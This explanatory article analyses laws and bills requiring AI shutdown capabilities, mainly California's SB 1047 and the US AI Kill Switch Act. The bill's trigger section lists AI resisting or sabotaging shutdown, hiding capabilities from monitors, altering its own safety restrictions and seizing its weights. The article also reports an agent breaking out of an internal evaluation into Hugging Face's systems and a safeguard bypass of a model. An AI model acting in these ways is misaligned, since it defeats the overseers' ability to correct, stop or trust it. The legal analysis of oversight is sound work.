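# Legal requirements that AI developers build a full-shutdown capability in advance

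## What it means to require a shutdown capability

A shutdown capability is the technical and organisational means by which an AI developer can halt its model, whoever makes the decision to halt it. Any company that runs a model on its own servers can at least switch the servers off. A few bills and laws go further and require the developer to have a shutdown method ready before anything goes wrong. The two best-known texts are American, and neither is law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers to have the means for a prompt "full shutdown" before training began. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not passed, would have the Department of Homeland Security impose a similar duty on the largest companies and would also let the department order a shutdown.

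People disagree about how a shutdown capability built in advance would affect government action in an emergency. Some argue that it lets a government stop one model or one group of users and later allow service to resume, where an unprepared government would use a cruder measure. Others argue that if the capability exists, officials will use it, and will use it more widely than the danger requires.

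Legal provisions for shutting down AI systems predate ChatGPT. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, promulgated on 9 June 2020, has an article on "emergency shutdown" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2020). The European Union's AI Act, published on 12 July 2024, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. California's two chambers passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress. Six weeks earlier, the US government had forced a company to withdraw two models without having such a law to rely on.

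### How developers train a model and serve it to users

Developers train large AI models rather than writing them line by line. They feed a network of simple processing units an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units when the network makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts. Some developers own the computing power and others rent it. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which training can resume if a machine fails or somebody halts the run.

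Training produces a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which are the strengths of the model's connections. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running the model, called inference, is separate from training it. When a user types a question, a server uses the weights to compute an answer. A developer that stops inference still has the weights, much as closing a document leaves the file on the disk.

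Most people use an AI model only through a product. The developer builds the model into a system by adding a chat window, filters for harmful requests and connections to other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. Other businesses send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software communicate with another's, so a shop's customer-service chatbot may depend on a model that the shop does not own or understand. Cloud companies also sell access, often from their own data centres. A halt by the developer therefore affects people who have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it.

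Some uses of a model are partly or wholly outside the developer's control. One example is an agent, an AI system that acts over many steps through tools and other software, with limited supervision. The model itself produces only output, such as a request to send an email, and a separate program with access to the email account carries out the request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that this program usually runs on another firm's servers. If the developer stops the model, the program may still act on instructions it has already received. Developers have even less control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because they can stop only their own copies.

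### What "turning it off" can mean

A developer can stop training, which leaves the weights as they are. The developer loses any work done since the last checkpoint and pays for the idle chips until training restarts. People using a finished version are unaffected. Stopping training can therefore address concerns about what the next version will be able to do, but it does almost nothing about harm the present version is already causing.

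Most people probably picture a shutdown as stopping inference. The model stops responding to all users, and every product built on it either fails or switches to a fallback. The weights remain intact, so the developer can start the servers again.

Cutting access shuts out some or all of a model's users but leaves the model running. The developer can close one account, block one country, or refuse a pattern of use that looks like an attack. This is the only way to halt a model that lets the developer treat users differently, and it works only as well as the developer can identify them. Developers also use their own models internally, so shutting out every customer does not by itself shut out the staff.

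A developer that deleted a model's weights would need another copy or a new training run to get the model back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither American text requires deletion. The California Legislature defined full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of a model's training, the model itself and its derivatives (copies and modified versions), so far as the developer controls them. The "kill switch" in the bill before the U.S. Congress would suspend a model but leave it recoverable, because a company under an order would have to preserve the weights.

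A developer might also take steps short of full shutdown, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its functions, suspending some accounts, or moving a dependent service to an earlier version. When the German broadcaster DW explained the bill in July 2026, it described different types and levels of kill switch for different kinds of failure.

### Four provisions behind one phrase

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping look mechanical and binary, a single act of turning off a machine. Most of what a legislature has to decide is not about that act. A complete stop law would contain a duty to build the capability, a power to order its use, a trigger, and terms for restarting. A legislature can enact any of these provisions alone.

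The duty to build a shutdown capability falls on the developer and applies before any emergency. The developer must have the necessary equipment and software, and someone with the authority and passwords to use them must be available at any hour. A power to order a shutdown is separate and belongs to a public authority, which can use it to make the developer halt a model against the developer's judgement. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Ted Lieu's office, makes the same distinction in describing the federal bill. It first describes a requirement that developers maintain the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, then adds that the act "also authorizes" the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown.

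A trigger is the event or finding required before anyone may order a halt or must carry one out. It may be an incident that has already happened or a harm that seems imminent. It also matters who decides whether the condition is met. SB 1047 would have had each developer describe in advance the conditions under which it would enact a full shutdown, leaving the company to decide whether its own model met them. Perez treats whose knowledge counts as a separate question from capacity, authority and trigger. In practice it affects the trigger, because the developer controls any threshold that only it has the evidence to assess.

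Restart terms specify what a developer must show before it may resume, who decides, and whether the shutdown order lapses if nobody renews it. A right of appeal is no substitute for these terms, because an appeal determines whether the order was justified, and a justified order can remain in force after the danger has passed. In a survey of forty instruments, Perez found none in force that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the company a right of appeal but contains no other provisions on resumption.

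A law can let the government order a shutdown without requiring companies to build the capability in advance. Under Article 60 of Korea's 2020 statute, the head of a central government agency may request an emergency shutdown where it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the same article only lets the science minister recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function, and it contains no terms for restarting. A Korean agency could therefore lawfully demand a shutdown from a firm that has never prepared for one. The EU, by contrast, requires the provider to build a stop button, but, as Perez observes, no public authority has any power to press it.

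This distinction affects how strong an objection is. People who fear that officials will overreach can object directly to a power to order shutdowns or to a loose trigger for them. According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation, so that objection applies directly to it. SB 1047 required the capability but left the decision to shut down with the developer. To object to SB 1047 on the same grounds, a critic must also argue that once the capability exists, officials will find the power to order its use elsewhere in the law.

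### How to test "narrow" and "reversible"

Both sides of the dispute rely on the words "narrow" and "broad", which are easy to use loosely. A halt is narrow if it affects only the model, function, users and period that the danger requires. To apply this test, one first identifies which model gives rise to the danger, through which function, in whose hands and for how long. One then asks who and what else the halt affects. The more it affects beyond the danger, the broader it is.

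On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that to be sure of complying the company had to disable both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. The halt covered only the models named in the order, but it affected far more users than even the order required, because Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality. Customers also lost the two models for every purpose, although the government's concern, as Anthropic understood it, was a technique for bypassing one model's safeguards,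 which a demonstration had used to find software flaws. A shutdown can therefore be too broad because of how the order is worded or because the developer has no narrower way to carry it out. Better drafting of the statute fixes the first problem, but the second can be fixed only by engineering done beforehand.

A full shutdown can pass the test for narrowness if a model has begun to pursue goals that nobody gave it, because every running copy may be part of the danger. Suspending a single account in that situation would be a smaller step, but it would be ineffective.

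A halt is reversible if the developer can later restore the earlier state and the burden of doing so is small compared with the harm the halt prevented. Reversibility is separate from narrowness. A five-minute worldwide outage of a chatbot is broad but reversible, while cutting off a single hospital during an emergency may be irreversible despite being narrow.

Three things need checking: what the developer can restore after a shutdown, how soon, and at what cost. Preserved weights allow the developer to restore the model, but not an agent's half-finished task or the customers a dependent business lost during the outage. Messages sent and payments made before the shutdown also remain, but those are harms from the system, not from the shutdown. The absence of restart terms matters because the servers may be ready long before anyone has permission to start them. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned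 to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive, once the company had trained a filter that blocked the technique in question. No statute had required the filter or set the return date.

Cost is the hardest of the three to judge, because the definition compares it with a harm that never happened if the halt worked. The comparison is unfair in hindsight, since a halt on a false alarm averts nothing and even a trivial cost would then seem to make the halt irreversible. The workable standard is the harm that the person ordering the halt could reasonably expect on the evidence available at the time. The cost includes the losses of everyone who depended on the model. Both American texts call for attention to the gravest of these, the risk that a shutdown could itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

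## California's SB 1047 and its full-shutdown clause

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill went through twelve versions before reaching the governor, according to BillSponsor's tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*. One line of the final text requires developers to be able to shut a model down. The extent of that duty depended on a definition that legislators rewrote several times, largely because of complaints on behalf of people who publish their models for anyone to download.

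### Which models the bill covered

The bill would have applied to very few models. Until 2027, a "covered model" meant one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and costing more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on new data, would also create a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

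The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that summer that no existing model was large enough to be covered by the bill. The biggest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, and the firm expected models to pass the threshold within a year. Because the bill's main duties began before training, a company would have had to work out from its own plans whether it was about to build a covered model. The bill let the company estimate the cost itself, as long as the estimate was reasonable.

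### What a developer had to have ready

Before starting the initial training of a covered model, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as stopping training, along with all covered models and derivatives the developer controlled. Derivatives included copies combined with other software, so a chatbot built on the model counted.

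Because of the word "all," a developer that could take its public chatbot offline but could not stop a training run or the copies its own staff used would not have complied. But the clause required only the ability to carry out a full shutdown, so a single master switch would have satisfied it, even if the developer had no way to disable one function or suspend one group of users. A stop built in advance can keep emergency action narrow only if someone builds those narrower controls too.

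The definition also had a gap, probably by accident. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out copies fine-tuned for less, though a court might well have treated those as the covered model itself.

The bill did not define "promptly" or prescribe a shutdown method. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is favourable to the bill, lists developers' freedom to choose their own method among the bill's merits. The bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance, but neither provision required anyone to test the shutdown capability.

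The bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure as any physical or virtual system whose failure would badly weaken California's security, economy, public health or safety. This duty was weak because it applied at the moment of shutdown and did not require the developer to find out beforehand which hospitals or utilities depended on the model. A developer that had not done so would have had little information to consider. The bill also did not specify how much disruption should delay a shutdown, or whether any amount should.

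The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training that described in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The developer could choose the conditions, but it had to state the protocol's requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether it had followed them, and it had to implement the protocol as written. A developer that committed to a full shutdown if its model copied itself to outside servers, but kept the model running when that happened, would have broken the law as well as its own policy.

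A developer could have tried to avoid this by choosing shutdown conditions that were unlikely to occur, or by amending its protocol when the conditions became inconvenient. The bill allowed amendments, provided the developer published a redacted copy of any material change and sent it to the Attorney General within 30 days. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted version. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could also compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so a developer with unusually lax shutdown conditions would have taken some legal risk.

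### The parallel duty on cluster operators

Developers often rent their chips, and the owner of the chips can stop a model by switching off the machines. Section 22604(a)(6) therefore placed a separate shutdown duty on operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, the bill's size threshold for models.

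When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to have the capability to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". Because this wording refers to the customer's models in general, it would have covered small models that the bill otherwise ignored. The operator did not have to consider critical infrastructure or write down in advance when it would act. An operator usually knows much less than the developer about what each model is doing, so its shutdown would tend to be cruder, but it would be useful if the developer could not stop the model or refused to.

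Operators faced smaller fines than developers. An operator could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

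### How the clause changed between drafts

| Version (2024) | Which covered models needed the capability | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Those without a "positive safety determination" | The model and all copies and derivatives on machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
| 5 June | Those without a "limited duty exemption" | The same, but only on machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences |
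| Amendments for the 18 June hearing | All | Any of: training, a covered model, all derivatives the developer controls |
| Final text | All | All of: training, the covered model and all derivatives, where the developer controls them |

The California Legislature's April draft of SB 1047 required each developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to create a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer could make this determination if the planned model would be no more capable than one that plainly lacked such abilities. Otherwise, the developer had to have a full-shutdown capability and keep it until tests on the trained model supported the determination.

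Trade associations objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, answered that the bill allowed developers to train a model without the finding if they adopted safeguards, including what the committee called a "kill switch". The committee expected that most developers could not make the finding before training, so most would have needed the switch at the start and could have dropped it later.

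By June the finding had become an optional "limited duty exemption", which the Assembly then removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the 18 June hearing, agreed that it was confusing to have developers assess a model before it existed. It added that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky and so had little reason to exempt some of them. The industry's complaint thus led to a wider duty, since every covered model would now need a shutdown capability for as long as the developer ran it, however well it did in tests.

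Legislators also softened the wording on written conditions. In April, the protocol had to describe the conditions that "would require the execution of a full shutdown". In the final version, it had to describe the conditions under which a developer "would enact" one, which makes it clearer that the decision belonged to the company. Legislators added the duty to consider critical infrastructure later, between the June hearing and the votes at the end of August.

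### The objection from open-weight developers

The April definition covered copies held by "a person", without specifying which person, so a developer might have needed the power to stop a model on a stranger's computer. Someone who publishes model weights does not have that power. Because the duty applied before training, a company that planned to publish its weights would have had to decide at the outset whether to build a remote off-switch into the model or give up the plan to publish.

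The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses "over which they have no control". It argued that this would make it harder to release models openly, and that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm.

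The California Legislature had already tried to address the complaint in its 5 June draft. That version limited a full shutdown to machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. People usually download open-weight models under a standard public licence of this kind. The Chamber called the exclusion hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

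The committee responded by replacing the whole definition. Its version let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than in the model itself, and it excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee wrote that people who download open models could "rest easy" because those models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text also excluded covered models outside the developer's control. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that the provision exempted most open-source models.

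The reply is sound but incomplete. A duty to do something impossible would have worked as a ban on publishing weights, and the Legislature had better ways to enact a ban if it wanted one. But under the limit, a developer that published its weights would only have had to be able to stop its own servers, even if most of the copies in use were on other people's machines.

Stolen copies fell outside the clause for the same reason, so a full shutdown would not have stopped a copy that thieves were running elsewhere. The bill required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights to the Attorney General within 72 hours, as a safety incident. The cluster operators' duty could have caught some stolen copies, because it covered customers renting the machines regardless of who had developed the model. However, it applied only to customers using enough computing to train a covered model,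 and running a stolen copy can take far less.

The Legislature also never defined "controlled". Earlier drafts mentioned machines "remotely provided by agreement", which clearly covered rented servers, but the final text dropped the phrase. A developer presumably still controls a model that it runs on rented servers. It is less clear whether a court would have found that the developer controls a model when a cloud company hosts it under licence and sells access to its own customers.

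The new definition addressed only half of the Chamber's complaint; the worry about liability remained. Developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, with no exception for copies they no longer controlled. The bill also forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. These rules mattered more to an open-weight developer than the shutdown clause did, because the developer could not stop the copies after release and so had to judge the danger correctly beforehand.

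### How a court could still have compelled a halt

No state official could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047. The final text let the Attorney General sue over a violation and seek penalties, damages, "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief the court thought appropriate. An injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, could have had much the same effect as a shutdown order.

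Section 22603(c) of SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from using a covered model, or making it available, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. If a developer kept a model online after tests showed that it gave reliable help with making a biological weapon, the Attorney General could have sued and asked the court to make the developer comply. If the court agreed, every customer would have lost access to the model. This would have been less than a full shutdown, because the section allowed developers to keep using a dangerous model for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law.

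If a developer's written protocol had promised a full shutdown under certain conditions, and the developer had carried on when those conditions arose, a court could have ordered it to carry out the shutdown, including stopping any training. A court could also have halted a training run begun without any shutdown capability or protocol, at least until the developer complied.

Earlier drafts were more explicit about this. The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model and its weights, but, according to the committee, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The California Legislature's June draft added a grace period. For violations before 2026, a court could not order deletion, or the shutdown of a model that posed no imminent threat. According to Foley & Lardner, the July text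 still included both remedies.

The final text no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion, but it also dropped the requirement of harm or an imminent threat for injunctions. That condition now applied only to the developer's civil penalties, so the power to issue injunctions was in one respect less restricted. Judges would still have applied the ordinary rules for injunctions, which generally require them to weigh the harm an order would prevent against the harm it would cause.

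This route carries less risk of overreach than a power to order a shutdown directly. The Attorney General would have needed a violation, evidence of it and a judge willing to act, and the developer could have argued its side and appealed. This takes longer, although courts can grant temporary orders quickly. A developer with a shutdown capability could not have told the judge that it had no means of stopping its model, so the judge would have had less reason to hesitate.

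The June draft included another possible way for the government to order a halt. Under it, a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. An advisory committee would have advised the Governor on the same matters, and the draft specified that the guidance would not restrict the Governor's authority "in any way". The California Legislature's comparison of versions shows that the division had been removed by 22 August, and the final text has no provision on emergencies. Deleting the passage did not take away any emergency powers the Governor already had. A critic who fears that officials will use a shutdown capability once it exists can fairly cite the June draft, which both required the capability and provided for guidance on emergency orders.

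### The arguments at the time, and the veto

Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the clause in its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It argued that some risks appear only after a model is in use, so developers must keep watching it and be ready to respond, "including shutting down the model if necessary". The group added that the bill promoted practices that leading companies already followed. The committee also noted that seven large AI companies had promised the White House similar safeguards in 2023. That argument is weaker for the shutdown clause than for the rest of the bill, because the promises the committee quoted covered testing, sharing information, protecting model weights and finding security flaws, but not maintaining a means of shutdown.

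The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the clause mainly by stressing how little it required. Developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and only those that cost over $100 million in computing to train. The argument is persuasive in the case of a company that runs its model on its own servers, since it can already turn them off and would mostly have had to add procedures and staff.

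Apart from the open-weight objection, opponents said little about shutdown in particular. The Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements in general "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained of "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". If that were right, requiring a shutdown capability would burden developers for no purpose. The Senate committee answered that prominent researchers and the heads of the companies themselves had warned of these threats. None of the opponents whom the Assembly committee quoted argued that officials would misuse the capability, perhaps because the bill left developers in control of it.

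The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Foley & Lardner, he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered, which is an objection to its thresholds. The firm's account of his reasons does not mention the shutdown clause. The veto is therefore poor evidence that Newsom rejected the idea of a mandatory shutdown capability, though the state's next law on advanced AI, SB 53, did not include one.

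## The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security, as well as the developer, decide when to shut down a model. SB 1047 would have left that decision to the developer alone. The new bill would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and leave much of the detail to rules that the department would write through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

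### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill covers a system if its developer used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it, valued at prevailing US cloud computing prices. SB 1047 used the same dollar figure but also counted arithmetic operations. H.R. 9917 uses only the dollar figure and does not fix a date for the price, so a system could drop out of coverage because computing had become cheaper. The definition also covers software or hardware that "operates autonomously" by using AI, so it may include the program that carries out an agent's requests as well as the model that makes them.

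The company must also operate the system, or a larger system that incorporates it, and offer the technology to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year. A company that provides the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

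The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, but the bill leaves unclear whether "such technology" means a single model or a company's whole line of models. If it means a single model, one released in March would have earned nothing the year before, so the most advanced system on the market could be exempt until at least the following January. Counting revenue from the whole line would avoid this problem.

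The wording would also cover a cloud company that hosts someone else's model and earns $500 million a year from it, whereas SB 1047 left unclear whether such companies were covered. A developer that only published its model's weights for download would probably not be covered, because it would not be running a service.

Both thresholds could change, because the department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI in national security, what the systems can do, and how developers release their weights, and it could consider anything else it found relevant. The bill sets no floor, so a later rule could reach much smaller companies. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the dollar thresholds could change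 only with inflation. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also determine which security incidents the bill covers, but the text gives the agency no power to rewrite that definition.

### What a company would have to be able to do

The department would have the same 90 days to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical means to:

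- stop inference of the system;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a use pattern that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. Perhaps a shutdown would also stop the software around the model, such as the program an agent uses to send emails.

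H.R. 9917's main advance on SB 1047 is that companies would have to be able to suspend particular users or patterns of use. A single master switch would have satisfied the Californian clause. Under H.R. 9917, a company would have to be able to block, for example, every request that resembled a known attack while still serving everyone else. The risks that can justify a suspension are broader than the emergencies the bill is about, and include any "violation of law or the terms of service" as well as a covered incident. A company would therefore need a way to suspend a user whom the department suspected of an ordinary offence, although the department could order it to do so only after a covered incident.

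The department would only have to consider requiring other narrow measures, in a graduated framework that matches the severity and immediacy of the risk. These measures include throttling the system, restricting or disabling one of its capabilities, and moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Since it could decide against the framework after considering it, a rule could comply without requiring any technical capability beyond the four in the list.

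The sponsors describe the bill differently. The release from Ted Lieu's office lists throttling among the abilities developers would have to maintain, as do Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) and CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The difference matters because Lieu's case for the bill relies on intermediate steps. In an August op-ed, he complained that the export-control directive against Anthropic had left officials "no graduated options". H.R. 9917 would guarantee one such option, the suspension of particular accounts, users or use patterns. The department's rule would determine whether companies had to build the others.

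Neither list mentions training. A company would have to be able to stop a model from answering users, but not to stop training its successor. The department could perhaps still order a halt to training, because its orders are not limited to the listed actions, but the company would not have been required to prepare for that.

The bill does not require companies to test their shutdown capability, though the department might require this by rule. It requires CISA to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days of enactment. The standards could come out up to three months after the deadline for the mandatory rule, so companies might have to build the capability before seeing the government's advice.

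The bill gives no later starting date for the power to order shutdowns, so the department could use it without waiting for either document. It could therefore order a company to shut down a model before any rule required the company to be able to do so.

### The events that would allow an order

Before issuing an order, the department would have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill defines four kinds:

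- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

Under the Act, only unintended conduct has to cause harm to count. The sabotage clause does not require the system to be at fault, so an employee blocking a shutdown might satisfy it.

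Loss of control has the widest definition: a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: the system disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, alters its safety restrictions without authorisation, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. These examples are serious, but they do not limit the definition because the word "including" introduces them. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described a loss of control as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the bill does not require any risk.

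Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its backlog of customer complaints, and the agent closes them all unread. Nobody is in danger, but the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, which would give officials a legal basis for issuing an order. They would be unlikely to shut down a model over this, and the bill would require them to keep any order proportionate. But AI systems misread instructions often enough that this trigger would do little to restrain a department that wanted to act, so the restraint would have to come from the proportionality requirement and the courts.

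The same trigger might not cover a model that does exactly what a dangerous user asks. The text refers to a goal that "the developer or operator" did not intend, but does not define "operator". If it is enough that the developer did not intend the goal, a customer who used a model for a forbidden purpose could cause a loss-of-control scenario. If the goal must be one that neither party intended, a model that obeyed a criminal operator would not be out of control, and the department would have to wait for another kind of covered incident, which might mean ten deaths. The graduated framework that the department must consider would apply when there was evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the power to issue orders has no such wording.

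### Why the bill may not cover the breach that prompted it

Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's wording fits this breach poorly. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Roll Call, OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking abilities.

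OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies because the episode began as a test. The department could reply that the test ended when the agent left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which does not describe another company's computers. The department's reading better fits the purpose of the exemption, which is presumably to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely without triggering an order. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so a court could accept OpenAI's reading.

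Roll Call reports that the agent combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with a model the company had not yet released. The bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, Broadband Breakfast notes, and an unreleased model has no customers or revenue, even if it is dangerous to outsiders. The department would therefore have had to base its order on the GPT model and show that this model met the revenue test.

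The bill's drafting stamp is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The sponsors had apparently settled the wording before the disclosure, which may explain the poor fit. The breach then gave them an occasion to introduce the bill.

Ted Lieu's office says in its release that the bill also addresses the problem with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this is doubtful too. According to Roll Call, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had followed its users' instructions, and the concern was what others might do with the same method. No covered incident had occurred, unless a goal counts as unintended simply because the developer objects to it. Even then, Anthropic could have argued that the researchers' work was structured testing. H.R. 9917 might therefore have required Anthropic to build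 better controls before June without giving Homeland Security the power to order their use.

### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their approval. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court could use this phrase to strike down an order for a worldwide shutdown over a minor fault, but the phrase covers only the incident, not the effects of a shutdown. The department would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, but the bill does not expressly require it to do so again before a particular shutdown. SB 1047, by contrast, required attention to critical infrastructure only at the moment of shutdown.

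As soon as practicable after receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation), tell operators and users, as far as it could, about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the department that it had carried out the order. The telemetry could help investigators find out what went wrong. The notice might help a hospital or a bank switch to a fallback, but the bill does not require the company to give it before the model stops.

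The department would then have to check compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It would also have to send Congress a report identifying the company, the determination behind the order and each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report and does not require a public version. It exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence for a shutdown.

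To see how the deadlines fit together, suppose the bill has become law and the department orders a company to stop a model at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, noon | The order takes effect, and the company must act as soon as practicable. |
| Wednesday 3 March, noon | The company's 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider run out. A petition does not suspend the order. |
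| Monday 8 March, noon | If the company petitioned at the last moment, the department's five days to answer run out. Silence counts as refusal. |
| Friday 30 April | The 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. run out. |

The model could thus be offline for a week before the department answered the company's petition, and the answer would come from the same official who issued the order. The department could also refuse without giving reasons, by not responding. But the bill does not require a company to petition the department before going to court, so the company could file with the appeals court the day it received the order and ask the judges to pause it. The bill does not mention such a pause, but federal appeals courts can generally grant one while they review an agency's decision. The 60 days to file run from the order, not the refusal, so a company that petitioned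 the department first would have less time to prepare its court case.

A company that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. If it ignored the order for the week in the example, it could owe up to $140 million. Before imposing a penalty, the department would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and weigh factors such as the gravity of the violation and any good faith.

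The deterrent would be weakest against the largest companies. The maximum penalty would be ruinous for a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, could in theory pay the penalty out of the revenue it kept by disobeying. The department would then need the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". That could include an injunction, and defying an injunction is contempt of court.

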